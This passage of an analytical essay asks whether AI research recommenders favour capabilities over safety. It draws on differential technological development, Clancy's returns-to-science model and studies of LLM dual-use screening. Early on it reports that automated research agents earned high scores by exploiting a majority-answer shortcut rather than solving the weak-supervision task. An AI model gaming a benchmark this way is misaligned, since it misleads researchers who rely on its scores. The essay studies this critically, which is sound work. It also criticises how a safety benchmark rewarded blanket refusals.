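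If a weak teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct answers 80%, and a student trained by the weak teacher 75%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

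The methods did not always carry over to new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but a second worked on mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods with a full-scale Anthropic model, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they did not apply the method in the best way.

The agents also found ways to earn a high score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without learning anything from the weak supervisor. A benchmark makes safety research easier to automate, but a recommender that relies on it can favour ideas that exploit the benchmark's flaws. The same happens in capability research, but users will usually complain if a commercial product doesn't work, whereas a flaw in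 supervision that nobody can detect may draw no complaints.

All three sets of experiments come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's own models. Even so, the experiments support a more precise version of Wehner's argument, which is that automated systems favour problems with reliable scores, and capability research has more of these. This is a fairly strong reason to expect systems that learn from experimental results to tilt towards capabilities. It is also a reason to expect that, within safety, they will favour making models resist known tricks over problems that are harder to measure, such as forecasting how a future model might fail. Wen and colleagues conclude that people's main task will shift from proposing ideas to designing good evaluations. If people succeed at that, the tilt would be smaller.

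### What paying users ask for

Companies have strong commercial reasons to use AI for capability research. CSET expects competition to make developers automate their work as fast as they can, even if they consider some of the effects undesirable. At CSET's 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to produce about a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

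The most detailed recent figures on such work come from Anthropic, which estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated them.

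The grades run from no use of AI to full autonomy. At the grade below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. The 26% figure depends on one Claude model's grading of work by others.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that bears more directly on the choice of direction. The test compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But as Tom's Hardware points out, Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when the researcher could have made a better choice. The test shows that Claude can often improve on a weak decision, but it doesn't show that Claude chooses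 better than researchers in general.

None of these figures separates capability research from safety research, though Anthropic's data on computing power come closer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research of all kinds about 12%. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, gives 6% to 12% for safety, but EconoTimes gives 12% as the share for all AI-driven research, so 6% is the more reliable figure.

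If those two categories can overlap, safety work could have made up anywhere from zero to half ($6/12$) of AI-driven research by computing power, depending on how much of the safety work was AI-driven. The published figures therefore can't show whether safety makes up a larger or smaller share of the work done by Anthropic's AI systems than of the work done by its people.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less of it than training a leading model. The result also depends on how capabilities work is defined. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the boundary of such work is too fuzzy for any classification to identify exactly which activities improve capabilities.

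An outside assessment suggests that the work is affecting capabilities. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

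Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. The headline figure concerns progress in capabilities, and there is no matching estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's safety research.

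Demand is probably the strongest of the four reasons to expect more capability research from AI systems inside companies. But a system that gives its users what they request adds no bias of its own. If a user has already asked for a faster training method, changing how the system ranks ideas would have little effect. Changing the ranking would matter more when a company gives the system a broad goal and lets it choose the projects.

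Demand and ease of measurement can also reinforce each other. Suppose a laboratory puts 94 units of effort into capability research and other work, and 6 into safety. If AI doubles the productivity of both, the ratio stays at about 16 to 1. If it triples the productivity of the first group because results there are easier to score, but only doubles that of safety research, the ratio rises to $282/12$, or 23.5 to 1. This could happen without the laboratory changing its priorities or its recommender ranking any safety idea below a capability idea.

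## What does differential technological development imply for the choice of research?

If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the effect on the public depends partly on which results arrive first. *Differential technological development* is the strategy of developing risk-reducing technologies earlier relative to risk-increasing ones. It implies that when a system recommends research directions, an idea that would bring a defence sooner may deserve a higher rank than one with the same predicted impact that would bring a danger sooner.

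### The argument from timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, in a passage that Nielsen (2024) examines in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought that probably nobody could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on some technologies, such as destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

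The order in which people invent technologies can affect how much harm occurs. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after they began long sea voyages. Inoculation against smallpox, a forerunner of vaccination, appears in Chinese records from 1549. Sandberg argues that vaccines would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World if they had come before the voyages.

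*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024) applies the idea to a whole portfolio of technologies. Its precedent is climate policy, which advances low-emission technologies to limit the harm from other energy sources. Some technologies increase risk, and others reduce it in one of three ways. Most of the examples below are Sandberg's.

| Class | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes one worse | Making a dangerous virus spread more easily |
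| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Lowers the danger without changing the risky technology | Encryption that a quantum computer can't break |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

The strategy works only if someone can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and someone has the power to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink et al. conclude only that both are "sometimes viable". An earlier version, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), calls the approach one lens for generating policy options, which people should then examine more broadly.

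Solar power is good evidence that the second condition can hold. Researchers and funders kept improving it for decades while it was too expensive to compete. Sandberg reports that the price of a panel fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. After ten doublings at that rate, the price would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the original. Early support can therefore make a substitute competitive much sooner, although a ranking of research ideas is a much weaker tool than decades of subsidy.

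### Sorting AI capabilities

Some AI capabilities also reduce risk. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, responds to proposals to put all development of leading AI systems under one international project. Such a monopoly would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous.

Forethought worries most about AI's ability to do AI research. Once AI can fully automate that research, progress may become too fast for people to respond. Under the proposal, only the international project could train a system that both used more than a set amount of computing power and was meant to automate AI research, design chips or produce something as dangerous as an engineered pathogen. Companies could still build other large models, subject to oversight.

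Governments would meanwhile pay for capabilities that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis, and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could offer grants, prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Forethought hopes that AI will become superhuman in these narrow areas before more dangerous general systems arrive.

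Keeping the two groups apart is difficult. Forethought concedes that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work, and one reader asked how anyone would define AI that can "meaningfully" automate research. Forethought answers that laws against fraud also work without a precise list of every kind of fraud. This approach is reasonable for a handful of closely inspected companies, but it is harder to apply to thousands of users of a downloadable model.

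A system that chooses experiments in an AI laboratory is part of the automation that Forethought wants to restrict, even if it ranks safety projects first. The agents that found fixes for deception and flattery in Anthropic's experiments used much the same skills as agents that make training faster. By Forethought's reasoning, a developer should ask whether to build such a system before asking how it should score ideas.

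### A worked example

Suppose that a technique for making a dangerous virus is due in month 24, and a vaccine that protects everyone against it is due in month 30. In each month between the two, there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. If $T_H$ is the month when the hazard arrives, $T_D$ the month when the defence arrives and $p$ the monthly risk, the total risk is about

$$R \approx p\,(T_D - T_H) = 0.1\% \times (30 - 24) = 0.6\%.$$

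Now suppose that AI cuts the time some of this research takes by 10%.

| What AI speeds up | Hazard arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected months | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 30 | 6 | 0.60% |
| Both | 21.6 | 27 | 5.4 | 0.54% |
| Only the hazard | 21.6 | 30 | 8.4 | 0.84% |
| Only the defence | 24 | 27 | 3 | 0.30% |

Speeding up both the hazard and the defence by 10% lowers the risk slightly, because 10% of the defence's 30 months is more than 10% of the hazard's 24. Speeding up only the hazard raises the risk by 40%, and speeding up only the defence halves it. On these assumptions, the risk rises from favouring the hazard, not from faster research overall.

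To keep the risk from rising, the defence needs a slightly smaller percentage cut in time than the hazard. If AI shortens the hazard's time by a fraction $a$ and the defence's by a fraction $b$, the unprotected period grows only when $24a > 30b$. If the hazard's time falls by 10%, for example, the defence's must fall by at least 8%.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result. It treats the whole 30 months as research, but a vaccine also needs trials and factories. If those take 10 of the 30 months and AI can't shorten them, cutting all research time by 10% moves the hazard up to month 21.6 but the vaccine only to month 28. The gap grows to 6.4 months and the risk to 0.64%, even though AI sped up both groups' research equally. Adoption can also be slow. According to Sandberg, the American military resisted the electronic locks on nuclear weapons for many years, and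 may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

The dates are also uncertain. If the vaccine is equally likely to arrive in month 18, 30 or 42, its average date is still month 30, but the unprotected period is 0, 6 or 18 months, which averages 8. An early vaccine doesn't offset a late one, because protection has no benefit before the hazard exists. This uncertainty raises the expected risk from 0.6% to 0.8%, so it makes sense to start work on a defence well before the hazard seems close.

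In practice, a defence may be only partly effective, and the danger each month may grow as more people learn the technique. Work on the defence may also have to wait until the hazard exists. If scientists can't begin the vaccine until they have the virus, and then need six months, delaying the virus only postpones the dangerous period. The useful project in that case is a way to develop any new vaccine faster.

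### What a recommendation changes

A ranking affects the risk only if it changes when the work happens. Let $q$ be the chance that a recommendation leads someone to take up a project, $m$ the number of months by which they do it sooner than anyone otherwise would have, and $s$ the share of that time that carries through to the finished technology. The expected change in the arrival date is

$$\Delta T = q \times m \times s.$$

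Suppose a recommender ranks a neglected step in the vaccine research first. There is a 20% chance that a team takes the advice, and if they do, the step happens five months sooner. The vaccine then arrives sooner by only half that time, because other steps also hold it up. On average, the recommendation brings the vaccine forward by $0.2 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ months, which cuts the risk by 0.05 percentage points, a twelfth of the total. If another team would have done the same work in the same month, the gain is zero, however important the vaccine is.

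The team also gives up whatever it would otherwise have done. If it would have spent the time on another defence, some of the gain disappears.

This is a reason to be sceptical of recommenders that learn to predict what scientists will study. The better such a system forecasts, the more often it will suggest projects that someone was about to start anyway. A safety project that everyone expects to succeed can therefore be a worse recommendation than an obscure one with less predicted impact. Sandberg similarly thinks that defences are easiest to speed up when few people have studied them, and that being unglamorous is often a good sign.

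### Is faster science worth its risk?

The worked example counts the danger of research but none of its benefits, which are large. The economist Matt Clancy weighs the benefits against the danger in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023, revised 2024), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, which funds efforts to make scientific institutions more effective.

Clancy compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year. Stopping delays the start of what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups can make viruses deadlier than any in nature. Everyone also loses a year of scientific progress.

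He explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. Let $U$ be the value of a lifetime and $d$ the added yearly chance of dying in a biological catastrophe during the time of perils. An extra year of danger costs $2dU$, because if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. The year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by a fraction $x$ through higher income and $y$ through better health. The costs and benefits balance when

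$$2dU = (x+y)\,U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{0.125\% + 0.261\%}{2} \approx 0.19\%.$$

The income figure is based on the assumptions that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25% and that each extra dollar matters less to richer people. The health figure comes from world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years, which is 0.26% of a lifetime.

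His full model adds delays. He estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas an engineered virus could spread worldwide within months. He assumes that the time of perils will begin in 15 years. He also allows a 2% chance each year of a change, such as AI transforming the economy, so large that we could no longer use past trends to predict what science will do, so he gives less weight to effects in the distant future.

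He estimates the size of the danger from a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included up to 89 "superforecasters" (generalists with good records on short-term questions) and 14 biosecurity experts. They debated the questions and then revised their forecasts. The table shows the results from his preferred version of the model. A value of 1 means that a dollar spent on science does as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

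| Forecast of the danger | Added yearly chance of death | Value of a dollar spent on science |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 |
| Break-even | 0.1315% | 0 |

Stopping science for a year would do more good than harm only if the danger were more than three times as great as even the experts forecast. At that break-even point, engineered diseases would kill about as large a share of the world's people every year as covid-19 did in 2021.

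The result is more impressive because the main model includes no defence. A year of science brings the danger closer, but only some larger change in the world ends it, much as in the row of the worked example where AI speeds up only the hazard. A monthly risk of 0.1% is about 1.2% a year, so such a hazard would reach Clancy's break-even point if each catastrophe killed roughly 11% of the population. If each killed fewer, faster science would still be worth the danger.

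The benefits of a good recommender could therefore be very large. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Clancy used made-up numbers to show the scale. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science, so making it 10% more effective would be like spending another $36 billion a year. At about $70 of social value per dollar, the gain would be about $2.5 trillion a year.

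### What reverses the result

Clancy's conclusion can change if an engineered virus might kill everyone or end civilisation, because the loss would then include all future generations. The superforecasters' forecasts in the tournament imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016%, while the experts' forecasts imply 0.02286%, which is more than a hundred times higher.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the value of the future. On the experts' forecast, the other effects of a year of science are together worth about 0.0214 years of the welfare of everyone now alive, or eight days. Dividing this by the added risk of extinction gives the break-even value of the future:

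$$\frac{0.0214}{0.0002286} \approx 94 \text{ years of present world welfare.}$$

Clancy's more exact threshold is 95 years. Anyone who trusts the experts and values humanity's long-term future at more than that should prefer to pause science. With the superforecasters' numbers, the threshold is about 19,000 years. A simpler version of his model, which counts larger health benefits, raises the two thresholds to 472 and about 91,000 years.

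Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are nearer the truth than the experts. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also gave higher odds to natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case slowing science can't prevent the danger. He also sees an even chance that faster science would help people escape it sooner. That leaves a probability of $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, about 6%, that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

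Clancy acknowledges that even a 6% chance of being wrong can determine the answer if the loss is large enough. He declines to calculate the overall expected value because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. Readers of his forum post, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, disagreed about how much to discount the distant future. One argued that humanity might spread through space and grow to between 100 and 10,000 times its present size. With a thousand times today's population, humanity would reach even the 19,000-year threshold in only 19 years. Another replied that we know very little about the world in 10,000 years or how our actions might change it.

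Clancy makes a strong case that society shouldn't slow science across the board to avoid ordinary pandemics. His case is weaker as a defence of capability research. He left the dangers of AI out of his model, partly because large companies, rather than the academic institutions he wanted to study, drive progress in AI. He also evaluates an average year of science, whereas a recommender compares individual projects, and a portfolio worth funding can still contain a few projects that do more harm than good.

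### Foresight

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg questions whether others can recognise research that could lead to a weapon if military censors during the Cold War couldn't.

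Views about which technologies are protective have also changed. Nielsen points out that in 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help reduce other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people today would describe work on superintelligence that way. Bostrom's list also included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default.

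Sandberg replies that foresight is often, but not always, unreliable. It is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release much more energy. An experiment designed to make a dangerous virus spread more easily carries an equally obvious risk. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI.

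The first draft of the Sandbrink paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), argues that the strategy can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Seat belts, for example, saved lives long after cars became common.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) goes further and questions whether regulators should steer research in advance at all. In his economic model, scientists choose between two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful, and people learn about the harm mainly by using them. Scientists crowd onto whichever technology is ahead because it offers larger rewards. Even so, he finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards usually works better than restricting research beforehand. Spreading scientists more evenly isn't always the best protection either, because more work on the leading technology may make it useful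 enough to keep despite the harm.

This is persuasive when a court can identify the harm and the developer can pay for it. But Gans's model has a second period, in which people can abandon a technology that has proved harmful. After a severe enough pandemic, there might be no second period, and no company could compensate the victims. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for rare, irreversible harms, though there is also the least evidence about these. Nielsen advises having independent people with varied views regularly reassess whether a line of work reduces risk.

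### Rivals

Sandberg also discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is true, a recommender can't prevent a dangerous project by leaving it out, and a less careful competitor will do the work instead.

But a delay has value even if the work is inevitable. In the worked example, delaying the hazard by one month cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points if work on the vaccine continues. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any attempt to separate them would fail within a decade. Clancy answers that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to change the world. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though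 they won't stop a determined burglar.

How long a delay lasts depends on the technology. Sandberg's history suggests that restrictions work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it. They tend to fail when someone with a strong reason to develop it can do so cheaply in a small space. He also finds that bans affect researchers more than criminals, because researchers usually work openly and depend on legal funding and prestige. A recommender used by universities could therefore slow the open publication of a technique, but it would do little to stop a terrorist group that uses other software.

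The number of laboratories also matters. Suppose that 20 independent laboratories consider the same dangerous project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

Sandberg and his colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". The same effect is helpful for defences. If each of 20 laboratories independently has a 10% chance of recognising the value of a neglected vaccine, there is an 88% chance that at least one will work on it.

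If all 20 laboratories follow the advice of one recommender with the same 10% chance, both figures fall to 10%. Sharing a system makes it much less likely that any laboratory will pursue the dangerous project, but also much more likely that they will all overlook the vaccine. This suggests that laboratories should share warnings about hazards but use different systems to search for defences.

### Defences that help attackers

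Many defences also have offensive uses. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which would have protected Americans, but critics feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who immunises his own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen considers vaccines protective on balance but says people could dispute particular cases.

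The dates in the worked example can be used to judge a defence of this kind. Suppose that publishing the vaccine research brings the vaccine forward by three months, but also teaches attackers enough to bring the virus forward by one month. The unprotected period shrinks by two months, so the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points. If publication instead brought the virus forward by four months, the risk would rise by 0.1 percentage points. The dispute over human feedback has the same form, because that work may have advanced both the safety and the capabilities of language models.

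Researchers can often choose a defence that gives attackers less help. Sandberg thinks protective technologies work best when they act directly on the problem, as sewage testing does by revealing an outbreak early. Researchers can also change who receives the results first. For example, someone who finds a software flaw can tell the company that maintains the program before publishing the details, which gives users time to install a fix.

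### The cost of delay

Slowing research also shortens lives. If, as Clancy estimates, a year of science adds 0.19 years to the average life, a year without science eventually shortens each person's life by about ten weeks. A recommender that ranked useful biology lower because of a remote danger could do real harm, mostly to patients who would never know that a treatment had been possible.

But changing a ranking doesn't stop science. If a laboratory takes up a vaccine project instead of a somewhat more promising study of metabolism, the public loses only the difference in expected benefit. Clancy prefers separate policies for accelerating science and reducing its dangers, with little attention to how one affects the other. He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually clear, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous. His position counts against a general penalty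 on risky subjects but allows the clearest cases to be treated differently.

Market pressure already reduces some dangers. Three de Havilland Comets, among the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen describes this as a strong "safety loop", in which companies improve safety because customers can see the danger and bear it themselves. The loop is weak when the harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure. Recommenders therefore have more reason to consider risks to outsiders than risks to a product's own buyers.

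Some delays are still hard choices. Suppose the technique for making the virus would also lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a month. Delaying the technique by a month would result in 1,000 more deaths but avoid a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Counting only expected deaths, the delay is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would kill more than a million people. Bringing the vaccine forward by a month would reduce the risk by the same amount without delaying the treatment.

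## Can a model be trained to flag dual-use research?

Developing defences sooner and holding back hazards requires telling the two apart, preferably before the work starts. A model could help by attaching a *risk flag*, a label for an idea that may raise risk and needs a closer look. Models can already pick out biology papers that touch on officially recognised dangers. There is much less evidence about how well their flags match expert judgement. Because dangerous ideas are rare, even an accurate model would raise mostly false alarms.

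### Labels from official lists

Biology is the easiest place to start because governments have already described the experiments that worry them. US policy defines categories of "dual-use research of concern" and sets separate criteria for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Legal duties vary between countries, but anyone can turn the definitions into scoring criteria for a model. AI researchers have no comparable list and still disagree about what counts as safety work.

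In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used only the titles and abstracts, which is about as much as many recommenders have when they rank an idea. A program searched these for terms from US policy and from the control list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls. It kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

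OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria. Nine covered dual-use research and three covered potential pandemic pathogens. The group wrote the other five to detect practical detail that might help someone misuse the work. Scores ran from 0 for no evidence to 5 for explicit evidence. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the method flagged a paper if its average on any criterion reached 3. It flagged 232 papers. At the same rate, including the other 1,361 papers would bring the total to about 550 preprints, or 1% of the whole collection.

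The flags in this study show what information is openly available, not whether a paper is dangerous or whether anyone could or would misuse it. When Sharma and colleagues applied the method to a study of how a bat coronavirus might spread to other species, it flagged the study, although such research can help prevent outbreaks. The model also had instructions to count indirect evidence, such as an experimental design that implies a concern not mentioned in the abstract.

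The choice of keywords greatly affects how many papers a filter removes. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) filtered a collection of coronavirus papers with three keyword lists. The shortest list removed 0.46% of the papers and the longest removed 70.40%. Lists also go out of date. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), which describes a screening system for chemistry, notes that new drugs and close variants of controlled ones keep appearing. Its system therefore checks the molecule and the requested action separately, since identifying a toxic compound is very different from making it.

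Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random preprints that their search had excluded, to see what it had missed. These averaged only 0.020 across the 17 criteria, so most contained nothing of concern. But that average could hide exceptions, because a paper that scored 3 on one criterion and 0 on the other 16 would deserve a flag yet average only 0.18. If one in 500 of the excluded preprints were like that, the search would have missed about 100.

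### Two models, two very different scores

The group measured how consistently each model scored the same paper with Krippendorff's alpha. If $D_o$ is the disagreement between runs and $D_e$ the disagreement one would expect by chance,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Alpha is 1 when runs give identical scores and 0 when they disagree as much as chance would predict. By convention, 0.80 is enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria, eight of which reached 0.67. The two lowest values were for criteria that the group had written itself.

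GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the same 1,000 papers much lower scores, averaging 0.19 across all criteria, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. Its scores were almost as consistent across repeated runs, with an average alpha of about 0.59 across the criteria, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4.1. Consistency across runs therefore doesn't show whether a model's scores are much too high or much too low. If a preprint server switched from one model to the other and kept the threshold at 3, the number of flags would probably change a great deal.

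Only expert labels could show which model is closer to the truth, and Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale human validation. They plan to compare the scores with expert-annotated papers. Their tests do show that the method can separate relevant biology from unrelated work, since 500 preprints from a server for physics, mathematics and computer science received an average score of 0.001. A useful screen also has to separate a dangerous virus experiment from ordinary virology, which is harder because the two use much the same vocabulary.

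### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that 1 idea in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a screen catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.8\%.$$

The screen would raise about 55 false alarms for every correct flag, because harmless ideas are so much more common than hazardous ones. A flag would therefore be a poor reason to reject an idea outright. The screen would still be informative, since a flagged idea would be about 18 times as likely to be hazardous as an average one, while an unflagged idea would have about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being hazardous.

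Adding a second review changes the results. The table shows what happens to 100,000 ideas over two stages of review with the same error rates, assuming the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's.

| Stage | Hazardous ideas | Harmless ideas | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first screen | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Still flagged after the second | 81 | 250 | 24% |

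The second stage removes 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismisses nine real hazards, raising the number of hazardous ideas missed from ten to 19. The first ten never reach the second stage, so designers should set the first stage to miss as few hazards as possible, even if that produces more false alarms.

The gain from a second reviewer depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Two language models that read the same abstract may both wrongly flag it because of the same alarming words. If the second model confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, only about 3% of the remaining flags would be correct. A second reviewer is more useful with different information, such as the full experimental plan or practical knowledge of the laboratory's methods.

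Human experts can supply that knowledge, but their time is limited. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each of the 5,085 ideas flagged by the first screen would need about 32 working weeks. If an independent automatic check first cut the number to 331, the expert would need about two weeks.

The keyword search in the bioRxiv study has a similar purpose. If such a search kept 4.5% of all ideas, including every hazardous one, the hazardous share would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 45. About 29% of the ideas flagged by the screen in this example would then be hazardous. But a hazardous idea described in unfamiliar words might never reach the model.

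A cautious screen that can reject ideas without review may exclude good ones. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) compared automatic screening with a committee's decisions on 959 proposals to a national funding programme. The screening tested whether proposals fitted the programme's topics, not whether they were dangerous. Cautious filtering with a language model wrongly excluded a large share of the proposals that the committee had chosen. A hazard screen could also wrongly exclude useful biology research.

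### Checks inside research agents

Some AI research systems already check for danger as they work. Co-Scientist, Google's hypothesis generator, first reviews the scientist's research goal and rejects it if it seems unsafe. It then reviews each hypothesis, excludes unsafe ones from its ranking tournament, and never shows them to the scientist. A separate agent monitors the direction of the research and alerts the scientist if it becomes worrying.

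Gottweis and colleagues tested the system with 1,200 adversarial research goals in 40 topic areas, but did not report how many it caught, so the benefit of these reviews is unknown. The system also hides hypotheses it judges unsafe, so scientists can't object when it wrongly hides a safe one, although it does keep a record of its reasoning for later audits.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, describe a system that turns a request into a finished paper. It has separate monitors for the request, the discussion between agents and the use of scientific tools. An ethics reviewer then checks the draft against research norms drawn from two AI conferences, and the system revises it. In a test on 20 tasks from each of six fields, this revision raised the papers' ethics scores by an average of 44.4% on the group's own scale. Because the reviewer acts only after the work is complete,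 it can improve what a paper discloses but not the choice of project.

The group also reports a 35% gain in safety over earlier systems. On 20 high-risk biology tasks, a version that refused nothing scored 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for two systems without its safeguards. A version that screened requests scored 4.83, but it refused 18 of the 20 tasks, and Zhu and colleagues gave every refusal a perfect 5. If the other two tasks averaged 3.3, the result would be

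$$\frac{18 \times 5 + 2 \times 3.3}{20} = 4.83.$$

The second version was therefore no safer on the tasks it accepted, and its whole advantage came from refusing. Refusal may well have been right for these tasks. But a program that refused every request would have scored 5, and the test included no ordinary research tasks, so it could not detect excessive refusal.

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks to SafeScientist. One is a running risk record, which passes every warning on to the agents that handle later stages. In SafeScientist, a warning about an idea does not reach the agents that later plan the experiment or write the paper. The record grades risk on five levels, from safe to blocked, and the overall level is the highest of any warning so far. Certain combinations of warnings, such as dual-use biology with hazardous synthesis, raise the overall level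 by one.

The other check examines each use of a scientific tool in light of all earlier uses. The next table shows how each addition affects results on high-risk tasks, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the underlying model.

| Version | Tasks refused | Safe tool use |
|---|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| With the running record | 89.5% | 79.2% |
| With the tool check | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| With both | 93.0% | 92.5% |

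The running record adds little by itself, though it seems to help more when used with the other check, which accounts for most of the improvement in tool use. Both slow the system, by 37% to 44% depending on the model.

The tasks behind these figures were also all high-risk, and GPT-4o graded safety. In an informal comparison on 60 tasks, its grades correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in physics and materials science. Swaminathan and colleagues also ran a version of Co-Scientist on four models from other companies, and it refused 12% to 20% of the high-risk tasks. This is weak evidence about Google's own system, which relies partly on safeguards built into Gemini.

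### Harmless steps that combine into harm

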